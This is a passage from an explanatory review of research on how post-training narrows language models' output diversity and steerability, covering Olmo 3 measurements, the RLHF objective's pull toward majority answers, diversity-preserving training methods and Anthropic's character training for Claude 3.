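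For wording, they counted the distinct phrases of one to five tokens in a set of replies and divided by the number expected by chance in that much text. For meaning, they converted each reply to an embedding and took the average distance between pairs, where 0 means all the replies mean the same thing. For logic, a classifier estimated whether each reply implies or contradicts each of the others. A score near 0 means the replies imply one another, 1 means they are unrelated, and anything higher means contradictions outweigh agreement.

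They also calculated an effective number of distinct replies, known as the Vendi score:

effective number = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

The λs are the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between the replies, scaled to add up to one. If the replies fall into groups that are identical inside and unrelated to each other, each λ is one group's share of the replies. Four replies in two such pairs have an effective number of 2, while three identical replies and one unrelated reply have an effective number of about 1.75. The calculation uses the same embeddings as the measure of meaning, so agreement between the two measures isn't independent confirmation.

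### Where the Think and Instruct models narrowed

The study covers 13 checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters, and 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions from PRISM. Each model gave 16 replies to every prompt. Two of the training lines went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in that order. The Instruct models answer directly, while the Think models first write out their reasoning, which the researchers removed before measuring anything.

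The table shows how much of the base model's variety in meaning was left after each stage.

| Line and task | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think, average of 15 tasks | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct, average of 15 tasks | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Think, stories | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Instruct, stories | 51% | 42% | 37% |
| Think, news summaries (XSum) | 20% | 14% | 20% |
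| Instruct, news summaries (XSum) | 63% | 18% | 18% |

On average, the Think line lost 62% of the base model's variety at SFT and almost nothing after that. The Instruct line lost 38% at SFT and another 23% at DPO. DPO severely reduced the variety of Instruct's summaries but only modestly reduced that of its stories. For stories, SFT, the imitation stage, caused most of the loss in both lines.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the Think and Instruct lines to the training data. Think's SFT used about 2.3 million worked answers from only two teacher models, while Instruct's drew on a wider range of sources. A model that learns to imitate two similar teachers will end up with roughly their range. Instruct's SFT also started from the Think SFT model, so the broader data restored about two-fifths of the variety that Think had lost.

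The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't vary the data alone. Instruct also had a different starting point and format. Broader SFT data mostly delayed the loss in these models, since both lines finished with only about a third of the base model's variety. This weakens the researchers' advice to use more teachers.

To check the effect of format, the researchers made the Think models skip their reasoning. On summaries of Reddit posts, this doubled the final Think model's variety in meaning from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. That result contradicts the researchers' own claim that skipping the reasoning restored variety on none of the tasks. Summary quality fell sharply without the reasoning, though, so some of the regained variety may just come from bad summaries. On most other tasks, skipping the reasoning made little difference.

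### Reinforcement learning without ratings

Six other Olmo 3 models skipped SFT and DPO and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. They kept 93% of the base model's variety on average. Their training used checkable rewards, such as whether a mathematics answer was right or a program passed its tests, rather than human ratings. A reward for correct arithmetic doesn't favor one kind of story over another, so this result doesn't establish that RLHF is harmless to variety and that the other stages are to blame.

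These models had also changed much less than the final Think model. They solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for the Think model, and their stories were no better than the base model's. The average also hides some large losses. On Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, three of the six models kept only about half of the base model's variety. The average is therefore weak evidence about what happens when people's preferences supply the reward.

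### Better stories, but fewer kinds of them

When each model wrote 16 stories for a prompt, the effective number of distinct stories was 6.9 for the base model and about 2.6 for the final Think and Instruct models. Yet an AI judge, GPT-4.1-mini, preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

These results are compatible, because a judge that compares two stories at a time can't detect that the other fifteen are much the same. The trained models are clearly better for a reader who wants one good story, but much worse for one who wants a range of ideas to choose from. The loss of variety is probably smaller than the figures suggest, since a base model's variety includes rambling and stories that ignore the prompt.

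For Think's stories, the score for variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the score for variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who counted only distinct phrases would have concluded that post-training had made the stories far more varied. The scores for logic stayed slightly above 1, so the stories still contradicted each other in their details.

### When losing variety is an improvement

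Suppose a base model answers a sum correctly in eight of sixteen replies and makes a different mistake in each of the others. If training removes the mistakes, variety falls steeply, but no user is worse off. To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues also measured variety among only the correct replies, on six tasks with checkable answers. Any remaining drop means the model has also lost some of the ways it could answer correctly.

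The share of the drop in variety that remained among correct replies depended heavily on the task. It was 83% when the prompt set strict rules for the format of the reply, and between 57% and 64% for mathematics. On two programming tests it was 38% and less than 10%, so on those tests the training mostly removed errors.

Real narrowing reduces what developers gain from sampling many answers and taking the most common one. On the school mathematics problems, this method raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4. Think had little room to improve, since it was already right 93% of the time. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, taking the most common answer made every model worse, because that answer was often the misconception.

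Stories and opinions have no correct answers to check against, so this method can't show how much of their lost variety was worth having. On questions about values, the lost answers could include minority views.

### An objective that favours a few replies

One explanation for the narrowing is the RLHF objective itself. When β is low, the optimal model can choose an output almost every time even if its reward is only slightly higher than the alternatives'. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a loss of diversity is the natural consequence of optimising this objective correctly. "Mode collapse" is the usual name for a model settling on a few kinds of output.

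Giving two replies the same reward doesn't make them equally likely. Training multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so a reply that started out nine times as common as the other stays nine times as common. GX-Chen and colleagues propose rescaling the rewards so that the optimal policy gives every kind of high-reward reply a substantial share of the probability.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that training without a KL penalty is worse, because it can widen the gap between equally good answers. In their simplified model of training, the ratio between the probabilities of answers i and j changes as follows:

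rate of change of log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢ × aᵢ − pⱼ × aⱼ

Here a is an answer's advantage, meaning its reward minus the average reward. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 50% of the time, another correct answer 30% of the time and a wrong answer 20% of the time. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0. The average reward is 0.8, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2. The push on the more common one is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, while the push on the other is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the gap between their probabilities widens.

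Sinha and colleagues call the eventual collapse inevitable, but it can be slow because the advantages shrink towards zero as the wrong answers disappear. The Olmo 3 models that went straight to reinforcement learning had no KL penalty and still kept most of their variety. The proposed correction divides each reward by how often that answer appeared in the group of samples. This works for answers that software can match exactly, such as the molecules in one of their tests. Applying it to stories would require a rule for when two stories count as the same.

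### Raters' liking for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of the loss of variety to the preference data. They argue that raters systematically favour familiar text, as findings in cognitive psychology would predict, and call this typicality bias. According to the summary by Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, even when two replies are equally correct, raters tend to prefer the one that is more probable under a base model.

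The formula for the optimum shows how much this can matter. Suppose the reward includes a bonus for familiarity, equal to α times the logarithm of the reply's starting probability. If the replies are otherwise equally good, the optimum becomes

new probability = starting probability^(1 + α/β), renormalised

When α equals β, training squares the starting probabilities. Three equally good replies that start at 50%, 30% and 20% have squares of 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing by the total of 0.38 gives new probabilities of about 66%, 24% and 11%.

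| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.8 |
| α/β = 1 | 66% | 24% | 11% | 2.3 |
| α/β = 4 | 92% | 7% | 1% | 1.4 |

The raters' preference can be very slight. With α at 0.1, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that they would choose A over C only 52% of the time. At that α, a β of 0.1 gives the middle row of the table, and a β of 0.025 gives the bottom row. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because a reward model that learned the raters' taste perfectly would also learn their bias.

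Zhang and colleagues' remedy requires no training. Their prompt asks the model to write out a probability distribution over possible replies.

Olmo 3 lost the most variety during imitation training, before any preference training, so typicality bias can't explain that loss. The bias is still a reason for developers to change how they choose preference pairs.

### Diverse Preference Optimization

Ordinary DPO commonly pairs the highest-scoring reply to a prompt with the lowest-scoring one. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep DPO's training formula but choose the pairs differently:

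1. The model writes many replies to one prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Replies near the top of the range of scores become candidates for the preferred reply, and those near the bottom become candidates for the rejected one. A setting, ρ, determines how far each group extends.
3. The preferred reply is the most unusual of the high-scoring candidates.
4. The rejected reply is the least unusual of the low-scoring candidates.

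A reply can count as unusual if the model gave it a low probability, its words are rare among the candidates, or an AI judge picked it out. When ρ is zero, the method is the same as ordinary DPO.

One test asked models to invent people, each with a first name, a birthplace and a job. Llama 3.1 8B named more than 10% of them Astrid. GPT-4o was far more repetitive, with only about 38 different jobs among 10,000 people. The researchers measured variety by dividing the number of distinct names, cities or jobs by the number of correctly formatted replies.

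| Model | Distinct entries, average of the three attributes | Correctly formatted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.2% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| Llama after online DPO | 8.5% | 99.99% |
| Llama after online Diverse Preference Optimization | 54.1% | 99.8% |

"Online" means that the model writes new candidates during training. The paper's abstract reports a 45.6% improvement in diversity over DPO, but that figure is the gap in percentage points. The share of distinct entries was more than six times higher than DPO's.

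The drop in the share of distinct first names under DPO, from 24.1% to 8.5%, overstates the loss of variety, because that share tends to fall as the number of people grows and the original Llama produced fewer than half as many valid people as the DPO model. The original Llama invented about 1,390 different first names and the DPO model about 1,160. Variety still fell, even though the DPO reward depended only on correct formatting.

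The abstract also reports a 74.6% increase in "story diversity", measured on a task in which the model lists five words that could appear in a story with a given title. The lists contained 74.6% more distinct words than the DPO model's lists, and their quality score was 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 11 of the DPO model's 16 lists included "witness", while no word appeared in more than five of the other model's lists.

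The gain was much smaller when the original Llama turned the lists into one-paragraph stories. With the same setting, the stories contained about 15% more distinct words than those written from DPO's lists, but their quality score was about 2% lower. That seems a good trade for a writer looking for ideas. However, the quality scores come from a reward model, which may score familiar text higher.

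### Creative Preference Optimization

Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, change how much each pair counts instead of which pairs to use. They multiply the DPO penalty for a pair by a weight that depends on the preferred reply:

weight = λ₁ × diversity + λ₂ × novelty + λ₃ × surprise + λ₄ × quality

Diversity is how much the reply differs in meaning from other preferred replies to the same prompt. Novelty compares the range of words in the reply with the range in those other replies. Surprise is how improbable the reply is under another language model, and quality is a reward model's score. The developer sets the λs. Gibberish would score well on surprise, but the weight applies only to replies that people already preferred.

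Those preferences came from MuCE, a collection of more than 200,000 human responses to psychologists' creativity tests, each rated by at least two people. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on about 42,000 English pairs. The trained models scored higher than GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash on diversity, novelty and surprise. The formulas for these scores had also helped to set the training weights, so the comparison favours the trained models.

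Ordinary DPO on the same data also beat the three commercial models on these measures. Training on preferences therefore doesn't have to make a model predictable, and may make it less predictable if the raters are looking for originality.

People also chose the more creative of two replies to a sentence-completion task, in 320 comparisons over four prompts. The version trained for diversity, novelty and surprise beat all four baselines, including GPT-4o. Adding quality to the weight made the model do slightly worse in these comparisons.

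Safety was a more serious problem. Ismayilzada and colleagues noticed that their models were more likely to give unsafe or toxic replies, even to prompts that didn't invite them. This may be partly because MuCE includes tests of malevolent creativity, in which people invent ways to do harm. The researchers didn't measure how often the models gave such replies, and they warn against using the models where safety matters.

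### CreativeInstruct

If the base model still has the variety, a developer could use it to restore variety to the assistant. In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) used an existing method that writes each text with two models. The assistant model supplies punctuation, formatting and tokens where the choice is fairly clear, and the base model supplies tokens where many continuations are plausible. They put special markers around the base model's passages and fine-tuned the assistant on 12,000 of these texts. The fine-tuned assistant writes without the base model and inserts the markers itself when it switches to freer writing.

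Asked three times for a story about the only person who remembers yesterday, the ordinary Llama began every one with "I woke up to an eerie silence". The CreativeInstruct stories all opened differently. Sahu and colleagues also tested Creative Preference Optimization on the same model and prompts:

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Effective number of stories | Relevance to the prompt (1–5) | Writing quality (1–10) |
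|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 2.9 | 3.99 | 5.93 |
| Creative Preference Optimization | 3.9 | 3.09 | 6.09 |
| CreativeInstruct | 4.7 | 3.39 | 6.65 |

Both methods made the stories more varied and less relevant to the prompt. A language model judged relevance, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored the writing. On a larger model, Qwen3 32B, writing quality fell from 7.39 to 6.32 and relevance from 4.76 to 4.01. The method may help less when a model already writes well, although Qwen3 32B also had to be trained on another model's text because its own base model isn't public.

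Three people compared sets of five stories on 50 topics. They found the CreativeInstruct set more creative in 70.3% of comparisons, which is fairly good evidence for its creativity. They preferred it for diversity in only 57.4%, which is not a statistically significant lead. Their judgements of quality agreed less often than chance would predict, so the researchers excluded them.

More varied output also seemed to help later training. Sahu and colleagues ran the same reinforcement learning for mathematics on an ordinary Qwen3 8B and on its CreativeInstruct version. On problems from a competition outside the training data, the ordinary model improved from 43.2% to 43.8%, and the CreativeInstruct version improved from 42.8% to 47.8%. This makes sense because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of samples that all earn the same score.

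### Models that are too varied

CreativeInstruct restores variety with SFT, the same stage that removed most of it from Olmo 3's stories. Skobelev and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two results, arguing that SFT does not inherently make a model's output uniform and that, with enough data, it moves the output towards whatever variety the training examples have.

The researchers measure variety by collision probability, which is the chance that two independent replies to the same prompt match or, for long texts, their average similarity. They then divide the model's figure by the figure for people. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means its output is too varied compared with people's, which the researchers call over-dispersion.

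Both errors can come from imperfect learning. If people split 50–50 on a question, two answers match half the time, so the collision probability is 0.5. A model that has learned a 60–40 split, in either direction, is too uniform, at 0.52. But if people split 90–10, their collision probability is 0.82, and a model that has learned only a 70–30 split is too varied, at 0.58. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between the human and model collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence between the human distribution and the model's. For example, if the divergence is 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1.

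They tested four small assistant models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Qwen, on questions from three large opinion surveys. The prompt described a demographic group, and the model answered as one of its members. Three models were too uniform, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth started close to 1. After about 3,000 human answers, all four stayed within 10% of the right ratio on every survey. Smaller amounts of data could make the ratio worse. The fourth model's rose to 2.2 on one survey before it recovered.

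Over-dispersion appeared in programming, where both Qwen models' programs varied more in structure than people's accepted solutions to the same problems. Both Gemma models' programs varied less, and typical ratios across the four models ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning on the human solutions moved all four ratios towards 1. Some of the excess variety may have come from faulty programs, because the human sample contained only accepted solutions, while the models' programs only had to parse as Python.

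In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) found that the output of several families of models, including OLMo and Pythia, was consistently less varied than the training data. This fits one of Skobelev and colleagues' experiments, in which they trained tiny models from scratch on an artificial language. Those models were too varied when trained on the smallest amounts of data and too uniform otherwise.

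These results suggest that the Olmo 3 models may have learned the variety of their SFT examples fairly well, but that the examples themselves had little variety. They also give developers a target, a collision ratio of 1, since more variety isn't always better. But a ratio of 1 only means that the model's answers vary as much as people's do. If people split 30–70 on a question and a model splits 70–30, the ratio is 1 even though the model usually gives the less popular answer.

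## Range of viewpoints: training a model towards one side

The views a model expresses matter, as well as how much its answers vary. A model's default is the view it gives when nothing in the prompt indicates which one the user wants. Its steerability is how well it adopts another view when asked. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan. That default does little harm if the assistant then switches. They use the term "default collapse" for when one view displaces the others in ordinary use, and "steerability loss" for when instructions to take a different view stop working.

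### How a 60% majority becomes 98%

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what RLHF does to the default when raters disagree. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that reproduces this split must satisfy

exp(r(A)) / exp(r(B)) = 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5

The optimal RLHF model multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward / β), which is exp(reward) raised to the power 1/β. After training, the odds of A against B are therefore

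starting odds × 1.5^(1/β)

If the starting model is evenly split, β = 1 gives odds of 1.5 to 1, so A makes up 60% of the output. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and A makes up 98%. Slocum and colleagues put the usual values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so ordinary training could turn a modest majority into near-unanimity.

The result assumes that the reward model fits the raters' choices exactly, that the raters represent the population, and that training reaches the optimum. With more than two answers, it also assumes that one set of scores can describe everyone's choices, which rules out majorities that prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A gets exactly 60% at β = 1 only because the starting model was evenly split. If the starting model had given A 10% of the time, A would end up with 14% at β = 1 and 86% at β = 0.1.

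*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that with no KL penalty at all, the model would give the majority's answer every time. Sinha and colleagues also argue that the pressure towards one side comes from maximising the average reward, and that the penalty only opposes it. This makes it slightly odd to blame the penalty, as Slocum and colleagues do. Developers could strengthen the penalty, but that would also tie the model more closely to the views it started with.

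### Splitting the penalty in two

The KL penalty combines two quantities:

KL(new model ‖ starting model) = cross-entropy − entropy

Cross-entropy is high when the new model gives answers that were improbable under the starting model. Entropy is high when the new model spreads its probability over many answers. Slocum and colleagues' method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each its own weight:

average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

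Ordinary RLHF is the case where α equals β. With two answers, the optimum is

new probability = starting probability^(β/α) × (share of raters who prefer the answer)^(1/α), renormalised

The table applies this to answer A, which 60% of raters prefer.

| Weights | A's share, starting from 50% | A's share, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| α = β = 1 | 60% | 14% |
| α = β = 0.1 | 98% | 86% |
| α = 0.2, β = 0.1 | 88% | 72% |
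| α = 1, β = 0.1 | 60% | 55% |

In the bottom row, A's share is close to its support among raters, even when the starting model rarely gave A. In actual training, however, Slocum and colleagues found that quality fell when α was high, and that a setting between ordinary RLHF and proportional representation worked best.

Researchers tested Soft Preference Learning by training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons and measuring the quality and diversity of its replies. The usual way to get more varied output is to raise the temperature, which flattens the probabilities from which each token is drawn, but this soon produces gibberish. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine pairs of quality and diversity measures. On six of the nine, it also beat more refined ways of sampling at high temperature.

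In a test of political opinions, each model wrote 32 replies to each of 60 statements, and GPT-4o-mini rated how far each reply agreed with the statement. When α was twice β, the new method produced a wider spread of opinions than ordinary DPO. Raising DPO's temperature to 1.4 widened the spread about as much, but filled the sample replies with stray words and code. The new method's samples were readable, though one contained a garbled quotation attributed to Frantz Fanon. The researchers didn't compare the opinions with those of any real population, so the formula is still the only evidence that the method represents opinions proportionally.

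More variety also reduces accuracy when only one answer counts. On school mathematics problems of medium difficulty, DPO was right on 9.0% of single attempts, while the mildest version of the new method was right on 5.8%. But on the hardest problems, where each model had 128 attempts, the new method solved 58% and DPO solved 49%.

There is also a decent argument for magnifying majorities. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the Anthropic data, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this disagreement is probably random error. If one rater in five picks the wrong answer by mistake, a model that reproduces the split will give the wrong answer a fifth of the time. The formula does not distinguish between a considered minority view and an accidental click.

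### Six scales of cultural values

The formula doesn't cover what happens when a user asks for the minority view. Dierking and colleagues tested this with 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, written by GPT-4 and checked by research students. Each question has two reasonable answers, at opposite ends of one of six scales of cultural values. For example, one scale runs from group loyalty to individual autonomy, and another from accepting uncertainty to wanting clear plans. A typical question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible.

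For each scale, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each end, making twelve runs. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They then gave each model three tests:

- The default test asks the question without mentioning a viewpoint.
- The steering test states a principle, such as putting personal choice first, and orders the model to follow it without exception.
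- The recognition test asks which of the two answers fits the principle better, regardless of what the model would choose.

A model passes a steering or recognition question only if it answers correctly for both ends of the scale, so a model that picks the same answer regardless of the instructions scores zero.

The table shows Llama's averages on questions outside the training data. The last column shows the results of a repair the researchers tried afterwards. The default starts at 50% because the two runs in each pair trained the model towards opposite ends.

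| Test | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After added recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both instructions | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both views | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The researchers kept all questions about work and family out of the training data. On those topics, the trained models chose the trained side 99% of the time and followed both instructions about 1% of the time. They evidently learned a preference for one end of the scale that extends to new subjects.

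### Steering in free-form answers

The loss was much smaller when the models answered in their own words. A language model rated these answers from 1 to 7, with 4 as the balanced point. Llama's default answers moved from 4.0 to 6.1, towards the trained side, although this training used only multiple-choice questions. When Llama was told to argue for the opposite side, its score for following the instruction fell from 6.3 before training to 5.1 afterwards, which is still clearly on the requested side.

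At one late checkpoint, the models followed both instructions on 0.7% of the multiple-choice questions, but they still averaged a score of 4.9 when they had to argue against their training in prose. The multiple-choice result therefore overstates the loss, because the models kept much of their ability to express the other view even though the instruction no longer affected which option they picked.

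### Training pressure and disagreement

Dierking and colleagues varied the length of training and how strongly it kept the model close to its starting point (β). With DPO, the model's default moved almost completely to the trained side at every setting. But steerability stayed above 80% with β at 2 and fell below 25% with β at 0.05 (converted from the paper's inverse values). A developer can apparently give a model a strong default and keep most of its steerability if β is high enough.

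With RLHF, the share of questions on which Llama chose the trained side rose from 52% at β = 0.2 to 92% at β = 0.001. Steerability in multiple choice fell at every setting, and it fell faster at lower β. In free-form answers, the models trained with the lowest β ended up the most steerable, and the loss of steerability depended on the length of training instead. The multiple-choice figures for RLHF are rough because the test uses the probabilities of the letters A and B, and at every setting these models gave the two letters combined less than half of their probability on average.

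The researchers simulated disagreement among raters by reversing the preference label on 25% or 45% of the training questions. Each question still had a single label, so this differs from the split vote in Slocum and colleagues' formula.

| Share of labels for the trained side | Default at β = 0.2 | Default at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 92% |
| 75% | 58% | 93% |
| 55% | 47% | 70% |

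Reversing a quarter of the labels made almost no difference under strong pressure. The reward models had learned which side usually won and scored it higher on nearly every question, including most of those with reversed labels. This had already removed most of the disagreement, so a minority preference can disappear from the reward before reinforcement learning begins.

However, the gaps between the scores were small. A reward model that had learned a general 75–25 preference would score the two sides 1.1 apart, but the typical gaps here were between 0.03 and 0.26, probably because each reward model had only six or seven updates. The formula's assumption of a perfectly fitted reward model clearly fails here. The small gaps may also explain why even unanimous labels moved the default only to 57% at β = 0.1, the top of the usual range. At β = 0.02, they moved it to 90%.

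### Can't or won't?

A model might fail to follow an instruction because it can't identify which answer fits, or because it can but gives its preferred answer anyway. In most cases where steering failed, the model also failed the recognition test, which points to the first explanation.

Dierking and colleagues then took the Llama models that had almost stopped responding to instructions and trained them only to say which answer matched which principle. As the table above shows, steerability returned to 95%, while the default mostly stayed where the earlier training had put it. Free-form steerability recovered to 6.6. Some runs had side effects. In one, the default fell to 35%, and in another, only 21% of the free-form answers were valid.

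Recognition training is a promising repair that takes few resources, but it doesn't prove that lost recognition caused the lost steerability. The two tests use similar wording, so practice on one may help directly with the other. Llama also passed more steering questions than recognition questions before any training, so a model can follow an instruction without passing the recognition test. Since the models could still argue for the other side in prose, one-sided training may only have taught them to ignore the stated principle when choosing between two options. Recognition training would then have taught them to use it again.

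A second experiment also weakens the link between steerability and recognition. The researchers trained Llama towards the majority answers of either very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans on US survey questions. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66%. Before the experiment, Llama gave the liberal group's answer to 82% of the political questions, so it was far from neutral.

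### Steerability in released models

Dierking and colleagues trained each model on one side of one scale so that they could attribute any loss to that training. They don't claim to describe deployed models, whose developers train for many goals and values at once.

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared released base models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families with their post-trained versions. Its tests steer a model with descriptions and examples. In one, the model is given some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey and has to predict the next. Across these tests, post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On general tests of ability in the same format, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2, so the models hadn't just become worse at learning from examples.

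The losses were sometimes small. On the World Values Survey test, accuracy fell from 42.1% to 40.4% for Gemma and from 41.6% to 39.4% for Llama. These drops are much smaller than the collapse in the one-sided experiments, as one would expect from broader training, although the two kinds of test are too different to compare directly.

Sorensen and colleagues also assembled data from more than 40 sources, many with answers that vary from person to person. They trained the base models on part of it and kept separate sources for testing. Each training text contains a description and several answers from the same source or person, and the model learns to predict every answer from the text before it. On new multiple-choice tasks, accuracy matched the base model's in 10 of 15 comparisons, was higher in 3 and was lower in 2. This training mostly avoids the loss that ordinary post-training causes,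 but it doesn't produce a chat assistant.

### Training towards a chosen mix

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to control the default directly. The developer chooses a target mix of views, and training adds a second penalty to the RLHF objective:

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model) − κ × KL(mix of views ‖ target mix)

They prove that, at the optimum, the new penalty changes only how often each view appears. Within each view, the model still favors the same replies as it would under ordinary RLHF. In the earlier example of a 60% majority, with an even starting model and β at 0.1, a half-and-half target with κ at 1 lowers A's share from 98% to 59%. That share can't rise above 60% however small β becomes, so the reward can no longer eliminate the minority view.

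The practical version, stance-distribution matching, works as follows:

1. An AI judge decides whether a question bears on the chosen scale of values.
2. The model writes eight answers, and a second judge places each one on a seven-point scale between the two sides.
3. The software keeps a running count of recent positions across all relevant questions.
4. An answer gains reward if its position is rarer than the target requires, and loses reward if it is too common.

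Dierking and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model in two runs, rewarding one side of one scale while setting a target mix on another. The divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in one run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the other, and the probability of choosing the rewarded side rose to 97% and 91%, respectively. The two goals were compatible to some extent, though neither run reached its target. They haven't yet tested whether the method preserves steerability.

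Counting positions across questions would let a model match a half-and-half target by always favouring the group on family questions and always favouring the individual on work questions. Dierking and colleagues think a mix across questions is arguably the more natural goal, but everyone who asked that model about family would get the same side.

### Who should choose the mix?

The targets in these two runs were convenient for testing but would be strange in a product. Neither gave any weight to the balanced midpoint, and one put half its weight on the two extremes.

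One alternative is to train a model to match the public's views, which is partly feasible. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on US opinion surveys. The average distance between its answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions left out of the training. However, matching a distribution can have unintended side effects. A version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost its creative ability.

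Someone still has to decide which public a model should copy. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a dataset for training models on the values of different countries, uses national averages as its targets, and these leave out minorities within a country. Training also reduced the differences between countries. Models trained with DPO kept only about 18% of the variation between them, and those trained with SFT kept 30%. *PLURAL* also warns that behaviour typical of a culture may conflict with what is desirable. For instance, the person asking may have good reason to reject the national average view on who should obey whom in a family.

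Companies may train a model towards one side without deciding to. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that commercial pressure for scale and consistency favours a single coherent way of answering unless institutions commit to preserving disagreement. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that keeping raters' disagreements in the training data reduced toxicity about 53% more than replacing them with a majority vote.

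A narrow default is right when the question has a correct answer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* recommends matching people's preferences only when no single answer is correct. A narrow default can also be sensible when the model lacks information about the user, as with the recipes.

Even on questions of value, a representative mix of answers may not help the person asking. Suppose an assistant tells 60% of users to defer to their boss and 40% to argue back, because that is how the public divides. Each user then gets one of the two at random. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes this kind of pluralism from presenting a range of reasonable responses and from adopting a particular perspective on request. The latter two seem more useful for personal advice. A proportional mix makes more sense when someone will look at many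 answers together, as in a simulated survey.

If a model is steerable, users can choose the view for their own conversations, and someone else has to set only the default. When that default affects many people and there is no correct answer, a citizens' assembly like the one Phan and colleagues suggest for political questions could choose it. Steerability would still matter more to a user who disagreed with the assembly.

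## Character: training Claude and open models on written traits

Character training starts with a written description of what a model should be like, such as curious, honest, kind and funny. The description replaces most of the work of collecting ratings for each quality, training a reward model on each set and deciding how much each reward model should count. A language model applies the description, either as a judge that ranks replies by how well they fit it or as a teacher that writes replies for another model to imitate. People still write the description and check the results, but they don't have to rate thousands of replies.

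Prose can also express things that scores can't, such as that a model should tell the truth without being unkind. Adding or multiplying scores for honesty and kindness doesn't express this. The drawback is that the judge or teacher interprets the sentence in each conversation, so any misinterpretation becomes part of the character.

### Claude 3's list of traits

Anthropic introduced character training with Claude 3 in 2024 and wrote the traits as statements in Claude's own voice. *Claude's Character* (2024) lists "I don't just say what I think [people] want to hear" as one trait. In another, Claude says it wants a warm relationship with people, but that they should understand it can't develop deep or lasting feelings for them.

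The training had four steps:

1. Claude wrote messages that users might send and that were relevant to a trait, such as questions about values.
2. With the traits in view, Claude wrote several replies to each message.
3. Claude ranked its own replies by how well they fitted the traits.
4. Anthropic trained a preference model, its name for a reward model, on the rankings.

No human rated the answers, but researchers watched how each trait changed the model's behaviour and adjusted the list of traits by hand. That checking matters a lot because Claude wrote the questions, answered them and ranked the answers. If it ranked answers as more thoughtful because they were long-winded, training would reward long-windedness, and only someone reading the answers would notice.

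Anthropic also had to decide how Claude should respond when people disagree about values. It chose to make Claude honest about its leanings, and in training it favoured broad traits, such as open-mindedness, over particular opinions. It rejected training Claude to adopt the user's views, which it saw as pandering, or to hold middle-of-the-road views, which are still one set of views. It also rejected training Claude to deny having views, because every model picks up leanings during training and the denial would mislead people. As for whether Claude is sentient, Anthropic taught Claude only that such things are hard to tell.

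Many users found Claude 3 more interesting to talk to, and Anthropic thought character training might be part of the reason, but it published no comparison with a version trained without it. Anthropic warned that an engaging model doesn't necessarily have a good character, and that an excessive desire to be engaging would be a flaw.

### Open Character Training

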